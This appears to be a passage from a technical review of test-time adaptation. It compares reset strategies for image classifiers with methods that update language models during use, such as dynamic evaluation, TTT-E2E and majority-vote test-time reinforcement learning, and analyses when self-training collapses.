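The simplest remedy is RDumb, which resets ETA to its trained weights every 1,000 steps. Press, Schneider and colleagues proposed it only as a baseline, but it had the best scores in their comparison on the three settings of Continually Changing Corruptions, at 49.3%, 38.9% and 9.6%.

It works because ETA reaches its peak after only about 200 steps (12,500 images) and then declines slowly. A network that starts again therefore spends about a fifth of each 1,000-step cycle catching up and the rest close to its best. Press and colleagues chose the interval by repeating four corruptions from outside the main benchmark until the network had seen 750,000 images:

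| Steps between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 42.1 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 46.5 | 46.4 |

Resetting the network every 125 steps interrupts it before its performance peaks. Intervals between 1,000 and 2,000 steps work about equally well, at least on this stream.

Resets also make performance less sensitive to the other settings. When Press and colleagues raised the entropy threshold from 0.4 to 0.7 times $\ln 1000$, which lets in many more uncertain predictions, EATA fell almost to chance level at all three difficulties. RDumb did not, because it resets the network every 1,000 steps, which limits the damage a bad setting can do.

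### What a reset gives up

A reset erases everything the network has learned from the stream, including what was still useful. Lim and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy in the hard setting by comparing the ten batches before each of RDumb's resets with the ten after. About 60% of the resets raised accuracy, by an average of 4.3 points, while the other 40% lowered it by an average of 11.6. The average reset therefore lowered accuracy by about 2 points in the short term. Resets still improved accuracy over the whole run, where ETA scored 0.3% without them and 9.8% with them.

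After a harmful reset, the network needed 214 batches on average to regain its earlier accuracy. Lim and colleagues conclude that recovery takes up 20% of the run. Since only 40% of the resets were harmful, the figure is closer to 9%.

The loss from resetting is easiest to see when the network was stable without it. Over the 20 passes through four corruptions, ETA kept its accuracy without any resets and averaged 35.9%. Resetting it every 1,000 steps lowered the average to 34.7%, and accuracy fell to about 31% in some of the passes that contained a reset. For ROID, which already averages its adapted weights with the trained ones, resets lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on the easy setting of Continually Changing Corruptions and 0.4 on the medium one, but raised it by 2.9 on the hard setting, where ROID is less stable.

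### Resetting when needed, and only in part

Lim and colleagues try to reduce this loss by adapting both the timing and the extent of the reset. Their method, ASR, tracks the concentration $C_t$ of the network's average prediction and a running average of it, $\bar{C}_{t-1}$. It resets as soon as $C_t$ exceeds the running average, and it resets only a share of the layers,

$$r_t = r_0 + \lambda_r \, (C_t - \bar{C}_{t-1})$$

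counted from the output backwards, because earlier research had found that damage from wrong labels starts there. With their values for a ResNet-50, $r_0 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_r = 20$, an excess of 0.01 resets the last 70% of the layers, and an excess of 0.025 resets them all. A penalty like EATA's then pulls the weights towards an average of their earlier adapted values instead of the original ones, to recover what the reset erased.

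Added to ETA, this gave 51.2%, 41.9% and 17.1% on the three settings, compared with 49.5%, 39.4% and 9.8% for resets every 1,000 steps in the same code. Harmful resets were about as common as before, at 38%, but they lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, and the network recovered in 32 batches. Most of the benefit does not depend on varying the share of layers reset. On ROID, always resetting the last half gave an average of 37.9%, compared with 38.3% for the variable share.

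The method needs more computation, taking 0.200 seconds per batch compared with 0.125 for ROID with RDumb's resets. Lim and colleagues also tuned its hyperparameters on 5% of one run from the hard setting, where it shows its largest gains.

The networks in one of the paper's tables do not simply return to their trained weights when reset, which may explain why the results seem to contradict RDumb. Among fixed intervals, 1,000 steps gives 16.0%, 5.9% and 1.1% on the three settings, while 10,000 steps gives 49.9%, 39.7% and 15.8%. The row for 20,000 steps matches an ablation in which Lim and colleagues removed only the adaptive timing, so the networks evidently kept the partial resets and the recovery penalty. When Lim and colleagues apply complete resets every 1,000 steps to ROID without these additions, the scores are 49.6%, 39.8% and 14.1%.

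The recovery penalty could explain the gap. It starts at zero and strengthens with every reset, so resetting every 1,000 steps brings it close to full strength within about 20,000 steps, while resetting every 20,000 steps gives only five resets in a whole run. A strong pull towards earlier adapted values, combined with early layers that may never return to their trained state, could bring back the errors that the resets should remove. This is an inference from the method's equations, and the table does not test it. The low scores apply only to this combination, so they are not evidence against RDumb's interval.

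Mishra keeps complete resets and changes only the timing. *RDumb++* maintains a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the network's entropy and resets when

$$\frac{|H - \mu|}{\sigma} > 2.5$$

On the medium setting, the rule's advantage over fixed intervals was 5.7 points when the corruptions changed fastest and only 0.5 when they changed slowest. This suggests the rule mainly detects a change in the images. A slow slide towards collapse would shift the running mean along with the entropy and might never trigger the rule. Mishra also tried moving all weights part of the way back, which was no better on average than RDumb. Lim and colleagues got better results from a different kind of partial reset, which restored some layers fully and left the others alone.

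### Fast adaptation or stable adaptation

EATA only adds a penalty to ETA's filter and loss, so comparing the two should show the penalty's effect. On the strung-together ImageNet-C, Press, Schneider and colleagues measured 43.8% accuracy for ETA and 41.8% for EATA. They attributed the 2-point drop to optimizing two conflicting losses, and in their plots EATA adapts more slowly to each new corruption. On the medium setting of the long benchmark, the same penalty raised accuracy by 34 points.

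Lim and colleagues got the opposite order on the shorter benchmark, with 43.6% for ETA and 47.8% for EATA. Their ETA result agrees with the earlier figure, so the difference is in the EATA results. Press and colleagues ran EATA without the clean images it normally uses, which may have weakened it. If so, a well-placed anchor need not reduce accuracy even on a short stream, and stability does not generally require losing 2 points.

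The other comparisons show a clearer trade-off, in which the safer network fell further short of what adaptation could have achieved. CoTTA lost 17 points on repeated ImageNet-C when its teacher stopped learning, and PeTTA's accuracy stayed at about 12% while ETA learned to classify more than a third of the images. RDumb largely avoids this trade-off because it lets ETA learn at full speed and limits only how long it learns before a reset. This depends on the network learning quickly. If a network needed 5,000 steps to reach its peak, resetting it every 1,000 steps would always interrupt it too early, and the user would have no labels for finding a better interval.

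How long the system will run also matters. A network that processes one batch of scans and then shuts down never reaches the point where ETA collapses, so an anchor may only slow it down. A camera that runs for months needs protection even if that lowers accuracy considerably, because the damage from a collapse can continue indefinitely.

### Does forgetting matter?

EATA, by Niu, Wu and colleagues, is meant to adapt a network without forgetting, and CoTTA restores randomly chosen weights for the same reason. Sun and colleagues argued that in online test-time training, a network in new conditions may as well forget the old ones. Which view is right depends on whether the old conditions come back.

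A system needs to keep its original abilities if it will receive its original kind of data again. Examples are a street camera that records clear weather after fog, a photo service that receives sharp and blurred pictures on the same day, and a language model that has to handle old documents as well as new ones. Forgetting is harmless when the change is permanent, as when a hospital replaces a scanner or a lens gets a scratch that nobody will repair.

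A network can also forget what it learned earlier in the stream, and some remedies prevent this better than others. A reset restores the original abilities but erases the newer ones, so it works poorly when the same few conditions keep returning. Over the 20 passes through four corruptions, ROID with ASR improved from 35.7% on the first pass to 43.0% on the last. It ended at 41.2% without the recovery penalty and at 35.8% with complete resets every 1,000 steps.

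If a model has forgotten the training distribution, the operator can easily reverse this by restoring the trained weights. Methods like Tent and ETA change only about 53,000 of a ResNet-50's 25.5 million weights, so a copy of the original values takes up almost no space. CoTTA updates the whole network and needs a full copy. It is harder to know when the old conditions have returned, and the operator has to decide this without labels too.

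Keeping the trained weights is useful even when forgetting does no harm. On Continually Changing Corruptions, forgetting clean images does not hurt a network's performance, but ETA still needed the trained weights to recover from collapse.

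## How far the record applies to language models that learn during use

Several research groups now update a language model's weights while it reads or answers questions. The failures of adapting image classifiers suggest an argument for expecting trouble:

1. Classifiers that updated their weights on unlabelled test data lost accuracy in long runs.
2. They lost it because they trained on their own predictions and kept the resulting changes.
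3. Some current designs for language models also train on their own predictions and keep the changes.

If all of this is true, those designs should lose accuracy in long runs too.

### Long runs did not ruin every classifier

The claim about long runs is too broad. On Continually Changing Corruptions, most methods became less accurate than the unadapted ResNet-50 in at least one setting, but ROID never did, and Tent did not collapse over 100 million CIFAR-10-C images. The record suggests a risk whose size depends on the network, the shift and the settings.

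Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *CTTA-T*, built a similar test for text, in which a model is given one new domain after another. For example, a model trained on film reviews might be given restaurant reviews and then book reviews. The tasks include question answering, reading comprehension and sentiment analysis. They report that every existing method they compared got worse as the domains changed, and they attribute this to noise that accumulates from one domain to the next, the same cause that researchers had proposed for images.

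### When the text supplies the target

Dynamic evaluation also keeps its changes, but it learns from the words that actually came next. If keeping the changes were enough to cause collapse, dynamic evaluation should collapse too.

*Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues, 2024) tested dynamic evaluation on 100 books joined into one stream of 11.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The models had between 150 million and 1 billion weights and normally took a gradient step every 128 tokens, or about 92,000 steps for the whole stream. That is about as long as the image benchmarks, such as Continually Changing Corruptions, which takes about 117,000 steps per run.

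With fixed weights, the total loss over the stream was 26.73 million nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). It fell to 26.38 million when the model kept its changes throughout, and to 26.20 million when it reset to its starting weights at each new book. Keeping the changes therefore achieved about two-thirds of the gain from resetting. The continuously updated model often did worse than the fixed one at the start of a new book, probably because it had specialized in earlier books, but unlike a collapsed classifier, it recovered. The researchers tried four learning rates and reported the best, so a user who had to choose one in advance might gain less.

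The recovery is expected given the loss function. If an update makes the model worse at predicting the text, the loss on the next passage rises, and the next gradient step pushes the other way. The user can also monitor the true loss during the run, which is impossible with Tent.

The method can still do harm. The clearest early case is the speech recognizer of Mikolov and colleagues, which learned partly from its own guesses and had a higher error rate on unconnected sentences. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, found more cases in recent open models. He let each model see only the last 2,048 tokens, took one step per 128 tokens and restored the weights before each new document. On models with ordinary attention, the loss fell by 5% to 8%. The learning rate that worked best for two of these models raised the loss of a 4-billion-weight model of another design on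 all 12 books he tried. At the same rate, the loss of a model that learns to fill in masked words jumped from 9.3 to 41.6 on the first book. Both models improved at lower rates, with a limit on step size for the second. These failures came from steps that were too large, and they were visible in the loss.

In another of Saka's experiments, training caused damage that the loss on the training text did not show. He wrote 30 facts into a 4-billion-weight model by training it on each sentence 20 times, without restoring the weights in between. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. In 94 of 200 answers it left out the marker that the scoring program looks for. Under more lenient scoring, accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, so its reasoning had worsened somewhat too. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change.

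The targets in this experiment came from outside the model, so correct targets alone do not protect a model's other abilities. Lazaridou and colleagues had found a milder form of this forgetting on older documents. None of these studies reports the collapse seen in classifiers, though. For dynamic evaluation, the absence of collapse supports the claim that the source of the targets matters more than whether the model keeps its weight changes.

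### Text that the model wrote itself

The borderline case is a model that writes a long answer and then trains on it as if someone else had written it. Suppose that at some point the model gives one word a probability of 0.7 and a single alternative 0.3. A gradient step of size 1 raises the word's log-odds by 0.3 if the word appears, and lowers them by 0.7 if the alternative does. If the model draws words in proportion to its own probabilities, the average push is

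$$0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0$$

On average, then, the step does not make the model more confident. Chance can still move the weights, and no outside text corrects them.

Many systems sample at a "temperature" below 1, which favours likely words and changes the balance. A temperature of 0.5 squares and rescales the probabilities, so the word with probability 0.7 appears 84.5% of the time. The average push is then $0.845 \times 0.3 - 0.155 \times 0.7$, or about 0.145. Entropy minimization would give 0.178 at the same starting probability of 0.7. Training on text sampled at a low temperature can act much like entropy minimization, at least in this two-word case.

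*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that trains on its own text. The method, TTT-E2E, reads through a window of 8,000 tokens and takes a gradient step after every 1,000, so that the weights store information from text that has left the window. It also takes a step after every 1,000 tokens it writes. For each of 512 sequences, the researchers gave a model with 3 billion weights 8,000 tokens from a book and had it write 8,000 more. A separate model, Qwen-3-8B, predicted this text better than text written by an ordinary Transformer. The researchers also read about 20 samples and found them reasonable.

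They call this a limited evaluation. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a low loss under another model does not rule out a decline in quality. The test also used at most eight updates on the model's own text, while ETA kept improving for about 200 steps before declining. How such a model would do after thousands of updates on its own writing is unknown.

### Models that train on their own answers

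Test-time reinforcement learning is closer to the methods that collapsed. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and changes its weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The reward normally depends on a known correct answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the correct answer with a vote:

1. Sample 64 answers to a question.
2. Take the most frequent final answer as the label.
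3. Give a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the label and 0 to the others.
4. Update the weights on 32 of the answers, then go on to other questions and later return to this one.

RENT, a related method from 2025, skips the vote and rewards the model for low entropy, as Tent does.

| Design | Source of the target | Weights changed | Reset | Longest run tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online adaptation, Rannen-Triki and colleagues | The text that followed | All | Never, or at each new book | 11.8 million tokens, about 92,000 steps |
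| Adaptation to one document, Saka | The text that followed | One matrix in each of the last quarter of layers | At each new document | 32,000 tokens, about 250 steps |
| TTT-E2E, Tandon and colleagues | The text that followed, and the model's own text when it writes | Part of the last quarter of layers | At each new sequence | 128,000 tokens, about 128 steps |
| TTRL, Zuo and colleagues | The model's own majority answer | All | Before each new benchmark | 80 rounds on the 30 questions of one competition |
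| RENT | The model's own confidence | All | Before each new benchmark | A fixed budget per benchmark, on up to 1,351 questions |

Only TTRL and RENT depend entirely on the model's own predictions and keep the changes throughout a run. The claim that some current designs repeat this old combination is therefore true of those two, and of TTT-E2E only while it generates text.

### What voting gained

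TTRL often improves accuracy substantially. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Training on one benchmark also improved its results on the others, so these runs caused no obvious forgetting. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it was nearly as accurate as a model trained on the same questions with the correct answers. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, *CoRE* (2026) measured an average gain of 20.4 points for majority voting over the untrained models.

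Ordinary training can provide some of this gain. TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500. The developers' instruction-tuned version starts at 73.2%, and TTRL raises it to 77.9%. The two results come from different papers with slightly different scoring, but much of the larger gain may reflect learning to finish an answer properly. On the easiest problems, the average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624.

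Zuo and colleagues also explain why voting can work when the majority is usually wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were scattered, and the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the total. Most wrong answers therefore differed from the majority answer used as the label, and correctly received a reward of 0.

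But a reward of 0 for a wrong answer does not tell the model which answer is right, and when the majority is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer. Wrong answers also scatter only when many are possible, and a multiple-choice test has few. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the changes in score in the main experiments ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9, much smaller than on the mathematics tests.

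### What happened on other benchmarks

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, not the team behind Tent) compared such methods on five models and six benchmarks. It gave every method the same amount of training on a given benchmark and reported final accuracy instead of peak accuracy, so a late decline would show. The table counts how each method's 30 runs ended relative to the unadapted model.

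| Method | Source of the reward | Higher accuracy | Lower accuracy | Collapsed before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RENT | The model's confidence | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| TTRL | Majority answer | 23 | 4 | 3 |
| Co-Reward | Agreement across different versions of a question | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| PC-Dr.DPO, their own method | Weighted vote, with caution after close votes | 27 | 1 | 2 |

Some of the drops are under a point and could be chance, but others are severe. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the smallest general model's score fell from 39.5% to 10.9% with TTRL and to 5.2% with RENT. Because these results come from language models, the expectation of collapse no longer depends on an analogy with images, at least for RENT.

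TTRL's three collapses and two large losses all came on the two added benchmarks, AIME 2025 and MMLU-Pro, and none came on the four that Zuo and colleagues had used. ETA also looked safe until Press and colleagues changed the test. Zuo and colleagues had named collapse as a risk, and two of their early attempts failed because of the sampling temperature and the size of the training batch.

### How a wrong majority strengthens itself

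*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the loop behind such failures. When a wrong answer wins the vote, the model receives rewards for it and none for the correct answer, so the wrong answer wins the next vote by more. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer 55% of the time and the correct one 45%, and the vote always picks the wrong one. A plain reinforcement step of size 1 raises the log-odds of the wrong answer by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability. After one step $p$ is 61%, and after five it is 79%. The first reinforcement step raises the log-odds by 0.25, whereas entropy minimization would raise them by only 0.05.

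Taking more samples helps only if the model is usually right. Wang and colleagues consider questions with two possible answers. If the model answers correctly with probability $\rho$, and $\rho$ is above one half, the chance that a vote among $m$ samples picks the wrong answer is at most

$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

With $\rho = 0.7$ and 33 samples, the vote is wrong at most about 7% of the time. If $\rho = 0.3$, the same bound implies that the vote is wrong at least 93% of the time with 33 samples, and at least 99.4% of the time with 65. Wang and colleagues note that outside information is generally needed to tell a confidently wrong model from a confidently right one.

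Their own method addresses only the votes that could have gone either way, by making more cautious updates when the majority was small. It also stores answers on which all samples agreed, and trains on them again if a later majority contradicts them. Without this store, one model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58.4% to 56.3%. The method still collapsed on AIME 2025 with two models that had solved fewer than 1% of the questions at the start.

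Other remedies change how the vote becomes a reward. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only under strict agreement, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases the reward on the whole distribution of answers, because reducing the samples to one label introduces a systematic bias.

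According to *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), earlier work on remedies treated wrong labels as a fixed property and did not examine how the model degrades as training continues. Zuo and colleagues left continuously arriving data to future work. The collapses above happened within training on a single benchmark. The expectation that models that improved on a benchmark would later decline over a long stream of new questions still comes from research on image classifiers.

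### Larger models and broader training

Current language models are far larger than a ResNet-50 and have trained on far more varied data. Size seems to help with voting. TTRL improved the 7-billion-weight model on all six of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks, and all of its collapses occurred in the general models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights. But RENT collapsed on two benchmarks even with the 7-billion-weight model.

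Relevant training may matter more than size. No method collapsed on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has about as many weights as the smallest general model but was trained specifically on mathematics. This agrees with the finding that image networks with low initial accuracy are more likely to collapse. The largest model in these two studies, with 32 billion weights, gained an average of 18.7 points from TTRL, compared with 14.7 for the 7-billion-weight version.

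A more capable model would also face harder questions. *Tool Verification* found that the share of questions on which the majority answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty. If people apply learning during use mainly to problems that the model cannot yet solve, a more capable model still faces the danger, but on different questions.

Broad pretraining makes many distribution shifts smaller, which reduces the need to adapt. Rannen-Triki and colleagues first trained their models on varying numbers of books. The more books a model had seen, the less it gained from updates on the test books, although the gain never disappeared. Adaptation would most help people whose data is unlike anything in pretraining, but the model's own answers are least reliable on that data.

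Language models normally use layer normalization or something similar, so they avoid the earlier failures caused by batch normalization, but not those caused by the gradient steps.

### Weights that start afresh with each document

Resetting the weights after each document keeps errors from building up, and in the 100-book test it also improved predictions. Saka's models took about 250 steps per book before the weights returned to their trained values, and Qwen3-1.7B predicted all 98 long books better than it did with fixed weights.

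But a system meant to learn a user's habits over a year cannot reset with every document. Books also have clear boundaries, whereas a continuous stream of conversations may not. Rannen-Triki and colleagues left the question of how to detect automatically when a reset is needed for later research.

Even within a document, the updates do not store everything. Saka let two models update their weights on full documents, then tested them with only the last 2,048 tokens in context. On tests such as finding a fact in a long passage, the updates recovered essentially none of the accuracy lost by cutting the text. On one such test, a 27-billion-parameter model scored 87% with the full text, 40% with only the end, and 38% with only the end after the updates. Saka concludes that the weights pick up style and vocabulary, while specific facts should stay in the context or in an external store.

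Xiao and Snoek think methods that adapt something other than the weights, such as the prompt, have more potential for large models. A wrong note in a prompt can also mislead a model, but a user can delete the note.

### Models trained to be updated

Most of the image classifiers that collapsed had never been trained to be updated during use. TTT-E2E trains the model for such updates by meta-learning, as Bartler and colleagues' MT3 did for images. This training adjusts the starting weights to lower the loss measured while the model updates on a sequence piece by piece. In a small experiment without attention, updates barely improved the predictions of a model trained in the ordinary way, while a model updated from meta-learned starting weights predicted almost as well as one with full attention. TTT-E2E also keeps a second set of weights frozen to protect earlier knowledge.

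At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E predicted text slightly better than a Transformer with full attention and processed the context 2.7 times faster. It was much worse at exact recall, finding a pass key hidden in a text of that length 6% of the time, against 99% for full attention.

Training of this kind prepares a model for the conditions it imitates. TTT-E2E's training simulated updates on real text, in sequences of up to 128,000 tokens, so it gives no direct assurance about longer runs or updates on text the model itself generated. The same limit applied to MT3, whose training simulated only a single test-time update.

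Some recent open models adapt during use without any gradient step. Saka's hybrid models keep a state in three out of four layers that a learned rule updates with every token. Gradient steps lowered their loss by less than 1%, which Saka attributes to the state already doing what those steps would do. The state belongs to the current text and does not change the trained weights, so the long-run failures of Tent and its successors are weak evidence about these models.
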